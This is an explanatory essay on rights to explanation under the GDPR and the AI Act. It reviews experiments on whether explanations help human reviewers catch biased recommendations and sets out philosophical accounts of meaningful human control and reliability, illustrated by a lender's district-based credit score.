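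A lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an officer confirm each result. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 22 mainly guarantees a procedure. The officer who reviews the applicant's file might notice the 12-point deduction, but the article itself does not oblige him to tell her about it. The article also restricts automated decisions based on data that reveal ethnic origin. Four-fifths of D's residents belong to the minority, so lawyers could argue about whether an address there "reveals" ethnicity.

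Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, for certain automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

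The judgment therefore requires an intelligible account of how the system used one person's data, which is less than the full model but more than a general description of credit scoring. An honest account would have to mention the address, so the ruling should reveal the district rule. But the Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, and a lender might try to satisfy that with the letter about debt. The applicant, who missed the threshold by six points, could reasonably reply that a letter omitting a 12-point deduction hardly describes the principles the lender actually applied.

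Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) compares the article's wording with that of the GDPR.

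The lender could hardly leave the district deduction out of the main elements of its decision on the applicant who scored 44, since she would have got the loan without it. She could also learn how much the officer relied on the score. Neither Article 86 nor Article 15 entitles her to the lender's reasons for using district or to figures on how the rule affects each ethnic group. She could therefore find out that she was refused the loan because of her address and still not know that the rule puts minority applicants 7.2 points behind.

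Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 until those provisions apply.

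## Whether explanations help human reviewers catch bias

European law also relies on human reviewers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights, and DWP defended its benefits model by pointing out that a person makes every final decision. Review protects people from bias only if reviewers can catch it. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Several experiments have since tested whether explanations help reviewers catch bias.

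### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a loan officer sees "44, refuse" beside the file of the applicant from D. To catch the bias, he has to notice that the recommendation depends on her address, judge that it shouldn't, and overrule it. He also has to leave sound recommendations alone. Approving everyone from D would undo the effect of the 12-point deduction, but it would also mean lending to people whose debts were too high regardless of address.

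A common definition of appropriate reliance, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that a reviewer agrees with the software when it is right and disagrees when it is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting a correct one is called *under-reliance*.

Counting agreements can be misleading, because a reviewer may have reached the same conclusion without help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and once after. They count only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice:

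AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right

self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong

Suppose the loan officer initially disagrees with the software on 100 applications, and the software is right on 60 of them. He switches to the software's answer in 45 of those 60 cases, so his AI reliance is 75%. He keeps his own answer in 10 of the 40 cases where he was right, so his self-reliance is 25%. He ends up with 55 correct decisions, which is more than the 40 he started with but fewer than the 60 he would have had by always deferring to the software.

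These measures don't quite capture whether someone catches bias. They count a recommendation as wrong if it gets the facts wrong, such as whether an applicant would repay. If the applicant from D would have defaulted, an officer who refused her would count as relying appropriately, even if the software recommended refusal only because of her address. An officer could also resist bad advice mainly when it hurts majority applicants, and his overall scores wouldn't show it.

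### Reliance when the mistakes are ordinary

Most experiments have tested people on ordinary mistakes rather than bias. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked 200 participants to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of software. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the software was 86% accurate, but that participants who disagreed with it kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman uses such findings to argue that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions.

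Telling people how accurate the software is may change their behaviour only modestly. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

Professional recruiters responded more strongly. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them to review 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's maths skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had software that was right about 85% of the time, others had software that was right about 75% of the time, and both groups knew how accurate their software was. They followed the better software in about 74% of cases and the weaker software in about 53%. Recruiters with the weaker software also spent about 11 seconds longer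 on each application.

This experiment is thin evidence that better software can lead to worse decisions, although people often cite it for that claim. Recruiters without software made the right yes-or-no decision 72% of the time. The better software improved this by about 2 percentage points and the weaker software by about 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, the weaker software's advantage was larger, but its statistical significance was borderline. The difference in time is much clearer, and it matters for bias because a reviewer who hurries through a file is less likely to notice anything odd about it. However, Dell'Acqua didn't test for bias or give anyone explanations.

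Evidence is mixed on whether explanations keep reviewers alert. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments in which people saw how much each input contributed to a recommendation. People's reliance on the recommendations became more appropriate in two experiments, less appropriate in two, and did not change in the other. *In Search of Verifiability* finds that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance.

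One reason may be that explanations often make people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples made participants more likely to accept correct advice than explanations based on the inputs did. But participants who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But participants did not override wrong advice more often. They overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

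An overall score can improve like this even if reviewers get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose 80 of a lender's 100 recommendations are sound, and explanations lead an officer to follow four more of the sound ones and one more of the 20 unsound ones. He gets three more cases right overall, but his agreement with sound and unsound recommendations has risen by the same 5 percentage points. If the unsound recommendations mostly affect minority applicants, the extra mistake probably affects one of them, even though his overall score has improved.

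It might be better to direct reviewers to the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of a system's explanations reported relying on the system more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. These are only correlations, and people who already trusted the system may have preferred its explanations.

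Explanations have made little difference to medical specialists. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant.

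*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. Adding a list of the factors behind an AI recommendation didn't increase its influence on the doctors. Their opinions of the explanations also didn't match how much the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a hospital can't tell whether explanations work just by asking its staff.

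### Diagnoses from a biased model

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of deliberately biased models with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to diagnose hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged two cases without software, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also saw explanations based on the X-ray images.

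Without software, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but this could be chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel out the harm.

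University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers was the same kind of fault. Ribeiro and colleagues were looking for faults when explanations helped them find a similar one in their classifier of online messages. The clinicians were diagnosing patients and saw only three biased predictions each, so they had less reason to question the model and less evidence to judge it by.

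### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

A reviewer might not understand what a highlighted X-ray means, but a statement that the software may discriminate is hard to miss. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave reviewers such a warning. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Germany and Italy, who each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

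The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Others received recommendations from a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

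Every participant who was given a model could see how it rated each characteristic. In one example, the generic model gave an applicant two plus signs for being a man and his rival two minus signs for being a woman. The researchers also warned users of this model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These users still followed its advice as often as other participants followed the advice of the fair model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

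To correct for bias, a professional had to notice that the model used gender, decide that this was wrong and be willing to act on that judgement. Noticing can't have been the main difficulty. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to overrule the software. The payment scheme also rewarded them for picking the applicant who had performed better, so anyone who thought men would do better had a financial reason to prefer them.

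German participants tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because participants could overrule its recommendations in favour of applicants from their own country. A lender that removed the district term could have the same problem if its officers distrusted people from D.

The experiment had no group that saw the recommendations without the ratings and warnings, so we can't tell whether these made any difference. Without them, people might have followed the generic model even more often. The experiment does suggest that telling reviewers about a bias isn't enough to make them resist it. The bias was also unusually easy to see, because gender and nationality were listed as inputs. A similar display of the lender's formula would show the applicant a minus sign next to her district,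 with no mention of her ethnicity.

### Accurate information that distracts from a crude rule

Extra information can also make a biased model look better. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a model that predicted whether candidates would pass the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers. Its only rule was that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

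On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The rule did worse because more of the Black men in the records had passed than failed. A reviewer who saw only the 93.7% figure could not tell that the rule was less accurate than predicting a pass for everyone.

The researchers recruited 83 people online and randomly assigned them to see one of three displays:

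- **Baseline** (28 people): the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and basic facts about the model's origin, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it.
- **Model** (27 people): all of this plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- **Everything** (28 people): all of this plus charts of how the candidate's grades and other characteristics compared with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates from the past.

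All of the information was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. The charts covered characteristics that the model did not use, which could give the impression that it did. The profiles of past candidates gave their actual exam results but not the model's predictions, so a reader could see that a Black man had passed without learning that the model would have predicted that he would fail.

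Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the baseline group did.

In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned possible problems with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, and one participant called the model fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

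There is fairly good evidence that extra information increased agreement, because participants were randomly assigned and the difference was statistically significant. The evidence that it made people less likely to notice the bias is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' classification of free-text comments and they report no significance test. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average rating of the model's racial fairness was 3.9 in the baseline group and 4.8 in the other two, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

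The participants also had only eight cases in which to spot a pattern. A loan officer who sees hundreds might do better, or might stop looking closely, as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done. Correll and colleagues added the charts and the past candidates together, so it isn't clear which increased agreement. They also didn't test a display with relevant information, such as a statement that the model had failed every Black man, so their experiment can't establish that people would ignore it. The experiment does give good reason to leave out irrelevant details.

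### Showing reviewers a disparity between groups

An obvious alternative is to show reviewers the disparities between groups. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The researchers based the prisoners' profiles on the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute. They copied each criminal history across profiles of Black and white men and women, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

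Every participant decided whether to grant parole in three settings: alone, with the software's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the software was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and how much each input contributed to the bias. The researchers measured how differently each participant treated the groups, for example by comparing the accuracy of their decisions about Black and white prisoners.

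Nearly all of these gaps were significantly smaller when people saw the charts than when they decided alone. Most of the improvement in racial gaps came with the recommendations. The average racial gap in accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points when people received recommendations and by another 5.6 when they also received charts. Daish and colleagues call the improvement over unexplained recommendations marginal.

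Both the recommendations and the charts were made up rather than produced by a real model. For each combination of race, sex and reoffending, half of the recommendations were to grant parole and half to deny it, so they were right only half the time and treated the groups equally. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed a high level of bias and half a low one. Participants had no biased recommendations to catch, so the experiment tested whether such a display makes people's own decisions more even-handed.

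Even that is uncertain, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Someone who makes only four decisions about each group can easily get three right in one group and two in the other by luck, which is a gap of 25 points. With 16 decisions about each group, luck tends to even out. The last row of this table gives the average gap one would expect from a person who treats everyone alike and is right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were:

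| Average gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone | With recommendations | With charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white prisoners | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The measured gaps fall in much the same way as the gaps expected from luck. The charts were only about ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank too, which also fits this explanation. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it was not significant. But the calculation suggests this effect could account for most of the change in accuracy gaps, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.

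However, the charts did not improve overall accuracy, which stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with the recommendations about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%). They also found the software harder to use with the charts. Although they had watched a video explaining the charts, they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and the group it disadvantaged 60% of the time.

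### Which information helps

These experiments differ in what they showed people, and also in whether the recommendations were biased and what the researchers compared:

| Experiment | Bias in the recommendations | Information shown | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | From irrelevant features | Image explanations | The same models without explanations |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | By gender and nationality | Ratings of each characteristic and a warning | A fair model with its own ratings |
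| Correll and colleagues | By race and gender | Accuracy statistics, charts and past candidates | The same model with less information |
| Daish and colleagues | None | Charts of ethnic bias | Recommendations without charts, for half as many decisions |

Only the trial by Jabbour and colleagues and the experiment by Correll and colleagues compared different amounts of information about the same biased model. In the trial, image explanations gave clinicians little or no protection against the model's bias. In the experiment, people agreed with a discriminatory model more often when they were shown many irrelevant details. It is unclear whether reviewers would do better with a list of inputs that openly includes race or gender, or with accurate figures on group disparities.

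The lender could test this by giving the same applications to three groups of loan officers. One group would see only the score, another would also see the attributions for income, debt and district, and the third would see how often the model refuses reliable borrowers from each ethnic group. The lender could then compare how often each group overruled refusals caused by the district rule and how often it overruled sound refusals.

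Figures on groups might not be enough for an officer deciding on one application. The lender's new model refuses 40% of reliable minority borrowers and 17% of reliable majority borrowers, but its refusals are equally likely to be wrong in both groups. An officer who learned the first two figures might start overruling refusals of minority applicants, even though an applicant's ethnicity wouldn't help the officer tell which refusals to overrule.

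## What it takes for humans to keep epistemic control

A loan officer who can overrule a refusal is "in the loop" but may still have little control over who gets a loan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about military robots. An operator whose task is to press a button whenever a light goes on takes part in every attack, but lacks the information or the options to influence it. States and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for this control that they think could also apply to self-driving cars and other automated systems.

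### Tracking and tracing

*Tracking* means that a system responds to the relevant facts and the human reasons that matter in a situation. One tests for this by asking what the system would do if those facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

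*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the lender's analyst knows that the formula works badly for seasonal workers but thinks that the officers are responsible for lending decisions. The officers accept that responsibility but believe that the formula works for everyone. Nobody understands both things, so nobody is likely to step in when the lender wrongly refuses a seasonal worker.

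A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack controls it, and a lender that used applicants' district to exclude minorities would also control its system.

Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts the two conditions to scientific knowledge. Scientists have *epistemic control* over an instrument, experiment or method to the degree that it responds to standards their community accepts (tracking) and some of them can understand how it works in terms of those standards (tracing). Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA. Biologists keep each step in line with current benchmarks and can explain how they got the final result. Such control makes bad science easier to spot, though it doesn't guarantee good science.

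Ratti's account is about science, where a discipline supplies the standards. Applying it to the lender requires a standard from somewhere else, so suppose the lender's board has adopted a policy of judging applicants on their own ability to repay.

The original formula therefore allows tracing but not tracking. Any officer can follow how the applicant from D got a score of 44, but the formula counts her neighbours' record, which the board's policy excludes. She would have got the loan with the same finances if she had lived at another address.

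A neural network could allow tracking without tracing. Suppose the lender trains one on bank records and tests it in a trial in which everyone gets a loan. The network forecasts defaults equally well in every district, and its decisions change when an applicant's finances change but almost never when only her address changes. This is good evidence of tracking for people like those in the trial, but nobody can say how the network combines thousands of transactions into a forecast. If the main employer in D closes, the lender will have to wait for new borrowers to start defaulting before it has much idea whether the network still works.

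Both conditions come in degrees on Ratti's account. A network that changes 5 decisions in 1,000 when only the address changes tracks the board's policy better than one that changes 80. How much tracing the network allows also depends on how strictly one reads the tracing condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the original framework leaves open, by design, whether someone must know a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves. A manager who knows the network's error rates and takes responsibility for them would meet the weaker requirement. Ratti's version seems stricter, since scientists must be able to explain how a result came about.

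### Whether machines push people out

Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, doubted that people could keep this kind of control over machine learning. As Ratti reports, he thought computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". People build the hardware and choose the architecture of a neural network, but the computer constructs the internal representations. These may correspond to unfamiliar aspects of the world that humans perhaps cannot interpret. Scientists can normally translate an instrument's results into the concepts of their field and then check them. If they can't translate a network's representations, they can't tell what the network is responding to or why.

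Ratti illustrates the difficulty with brain scans. A psychiatrist can help developers choose features that matter in psychiatry, such as the thickness of the cortex, for a model to use. Increasingly, though, networks construct their own features from the raw image, and these may mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Humphreys also stressed that a network spreads each feature over many units and uses each unit to help represent many features. Cammarata estimates that most neuron signals in one language model have a single main function, which suggests that this problem is less severe than Humphreys feared, at least in some models. But a person who can describe the parts of a network may still not know how they combine.

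One of Ratti's two replies is that opacity reduces control only for some purposes. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to know which molecules and processes are involved and how they are organised, and they can't extract that from a model with a huge number of variables. But biologists who want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, which give them the standards they need to check the results.

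The other reply is that people make most of the decisions that shape a model. They define the problem, collect the data, choose how to measure success and decide when to use the result. Even vague aims that everyone shares have to become specific. Suppose the lender wants an "accurate" model and compares candidates by the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of refusals that are correct) with recall (the share of defaulters whom the model refuses):

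F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Someone has to choose the F-score's β. A value above 1 gives more weight to catching defaulters, and a value below 1 gives more weight to not flagging reliable borrowers. Suppose model A has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, while model B has 50% and 70%. With β at 0.5, A scores higher, at 0.67 to B's 0.53. With β at 2, B scores higher, at 0.65 to A's 0.44. Aims can also conflict. For example, a hospital that wants representative data may have to include incomplete records from a poorly served area.

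These choices give people real control over what a model is for and how they judge it, but much less over how the model reaches its target. Stanford researchers chose the images, labels and tests for their skin-cancer classifier, and it still learned to respond to rulers. Ratti concludes only that control is partial, which seems right.

Ratti adds that the tools in turn limit people's choices. Biologists traditionally aim to explain mechanisms, but those who adopt machine learning tend to move towards prediction and classification, because the tools do these well. Similarly, a team adapting a very large model to a new task may have the resources to adjust only a small part of it, so the model's size limits how the team can adapt it. Ratti suspects that all scientific methods have such effects. A lender that has bought software to predict who will default could likewise have less reason to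 ask why loans in D fail, although the answer might be that earlier lenders charged people there too much.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think that people can do without tracing if a system is reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that medical experts often don't know why treatments work. Insisting on explainable software in these areas of medicine, when it makes diagnoses less accurate, could leave diseases undetected or expose patients to needless tests. Some critics have called a preference for interpretable medical software a "lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

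Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar conclusion through a theory called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a doctor has good grounds to believe a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the program is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain the recommendation. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defines a reliable system as one that gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time, over an appropriate range of cases. A good record so far is not enough, because the system must also tend to do well in cases it hasn't met. Durán lists three types of evidence for this, which he calls reliability indicators:

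- **Technical performance:** developers validate the system against independent data, handle errors properly and use methods with a history of success. The makers of Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, had tested its software poorly and given operators cryptic error messages.
- **Scientific practice:** experts build relevant theories and concepts into the system, and connect its outputs with what their field already knows.
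- **Social scrutiny:** other people debate the results and decide how much error to tolerate. After a program called BenevolentAI suggested an arthritis drug for COVID-19, a critic warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the concern but continued to study the drug.

Durán uses a 2016 case to explain why accuracy alone is not enough. Two computer scientists trained a neural network on over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. It classified faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the network had found a real pattern. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the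 network had no connection with any research on crime. It would also fail Sullivan's requirement for evidence linking a model to the world, for much the same reason.

Computational reliabilism is therefore more demanding than it first appears. The lender would have to validate its model, show that the inputs are relevant to repayment, and expose the results to critics. Durán accepts that the indicators of reliability can conflict and doesn't say how to rank them. They may also be valid only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but only a fraction of its results matched or came close to local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark. Someone has to decide whether evidence from one place applies in another, so computational reliabilism still requires people who understand how others built and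 tested the model, even though it doesn't require looking inside it.

A model that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most members of a small group. Suppose a model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 applications, so it is 95% accurate. If 120 of those mistakes fall on a group of 200 night-shift workers, the model is wrong about 60% of them and only about 4% of everyone else. Krishnan would point out that an audit of that group could reveal this without any explanation of the model.

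### From accurate software to good decisions

Buijsman challenges the reliability view by arguing that even if only results matter, those results are the final decisions, which people usually make after seeing the software's output. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, participants were 55.5% accurate on their own and 53.9% accurate with help from much more accurate software, because they usually ignored the software when they disagreed with it.

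His other argument concerns improvement over time. Someone may accept all the facts behind a decision but object to the reasoning, which she can't do if nobody knows what the reasoning was. Developers also need to know why a mistake happened to prevent it from recurring. Sometimes they can guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and the shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious, but subtler mistakes may leave no such clue.

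The first argument shows that accurate software is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation tools have barely helped reviewers. He suggests that they failed because they didn't produce understanding, since people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the software would do. That is plausible, but the only positive evidence left that explanations help is a few studies of ones designed for particular tasks. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, there is no objection to it based on results.

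Instead of banning opaque systems from important decisions, Buijsman proposes giving them a role in which humans can explain the decision without referring to the software. He describes three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors diagnose the patient from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
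- In a trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for more tests.
- A health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee assesses all the others without help from the software, so a person can explain every rejection.

The sepsis design could work well for a lender. Software that suggested asking an applicant for proof of a permanent job would help the loan officer without telling him what to decide. But even a complete explanation of the final decision can leave out the software's influence. If the software rarely suggested a certain test for women, doctors could honestly explain each diagnosis by the tests they had run and never mention the missing one.

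The insurer's design has a similar weakness. Suppose the lender's new model approves the people it considers safe and sends everyone else to an officer, who never sees a score. The 200 of 500 reliable minority borrowers and 120 of 700 reliable majority borrowers whom the model would have refused in the trial now go to the officer. If he is completely fair and approves three-quarters of the reliable borrowers he sees from each group, he will refuse 50 from the minority and 30 from the majority, or 10% and 4.3% of all reliable borrowers in those groups. Far fewer reliable borrowers are refused, and each of them can ask a human for reasons. Yet a reliable minority borrower is still 2.3 times as likely to be refused as a reliable majority borrower, as before, and the officer's reasons can't explain the difference. The lender would still need to audit the model that decides who has to see the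 officer.

### Knowing and controlling

An explanation of a decision gives people control only if they know enough to judge it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines software that rejects a loan application because of a high ratio of debt to income. The applicant can understand this but may not know whether her ratio is high enough to justify a refusal. Someone who knows lending can tell, so Robbins thinks explanations meant to preserve control should go to the person using the software.

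Robbins also argues that people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. This goes too far, because the lender may know that income and debt are acceptable and ethnicity is not, but still need to learn from data how much income should offset a given debt. It can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. But Robbins is right that a reviewer can't judge an unfamiliar reason, such as a deduction for applying after midnight, without further research.

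Reviewers seldom have time to check explanations thoroughly. A loan officer who handles 80 applications in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If he spends 15 minutes checking the explanation for 20 of them, he has three minutes left for each of the others. A lender that wants its officers to question the software has to give them fewer applications or choose carefully which ones they should check.

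Finally, someone needs the power to change the system. The officer may be able to approve one applicant from D, but the model will still take 12 points from the next one. The analyst could delete the district term but never meets an applicant. Amsterdam's committee of welfare recipients could object to the pilot but not stop it. Even people with the power to overrule a biased model may not use it, as happened in the experiment with recruiters and bankers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the design to include institutions as well as machines, so that people have the training and motivation to do what others expect of them. The lender could require its analyst to investigate whenever officers repeatedly overrule the same kind of refusal, and give a named manager the authority to suspend the model.

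Even a developer with full authority over a model may not be able to repair it precisely. Buijsman points out that there are few ways to change a neural network's behaviour besides retraining it on different data. Researchers can adjust particular internal components, but these interact in so many ways that the side effects are hard to predict. With a four-term formula, the lender can delete the district term and calculate every new score in advance. This ease of repair is a reason to prefer readable models, separate from their use in explaining decisions to applicants.

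### When people disagree about the standard

So far the lender's board has set the standard, but other people may reject it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept tracking as a condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons are relevant. For example, a bank's shareholders and a refused borrower would probably disagree about whether a model that minimises the bank's losses meets the condition.

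Reliability has the same problem. Durán counts a system as reliable if its outputs are mostly true. A lender can check whether a borrower missed three payments, but it is much harder to check whether someone is a "good employee" or "investigation worthy". In Durán's example, a programmer could define health by normal biological measurements, but a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful would consider a member unhealthy after receiving one, whatever the measurements. A program could be highly reliable by one definition and unreliable by the other, and testing it on more patients wouldn't determine which definition to use.

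Sometimes even one person's reasons don't settle a choice. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't decide the question. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. Software that assigns a numerical weight to every reason will nearly always produce a winner, but the weights may have been invented for the purpose. If a program recommends giving an organ to patient A because A is younger, the doctor can't justify the recommendation to patient B without knowing what counted in B's favour and how the program weighed that against A's age.

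The lender can at least find out which decisions depend on a disputed judgement. Suppose it scores 1,000 applicants, and some board members want a threshold of 45 while others want 55. If 700 applicants score 55 or more and 180 score below 45, the two sides agree about those 880, provided they accept the scores. The other 120 would get a loan only under the lower threshold. Some theorists think that software should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski warns that such software would be of limited use if these cases were common. The board could send all 120 to officers, who would need guidance on how to choose, or it could vote on a threshold and publish its reasons. Either way, the software can't make this judgement, and an applicant who scores 50 has good reason to ask who did.
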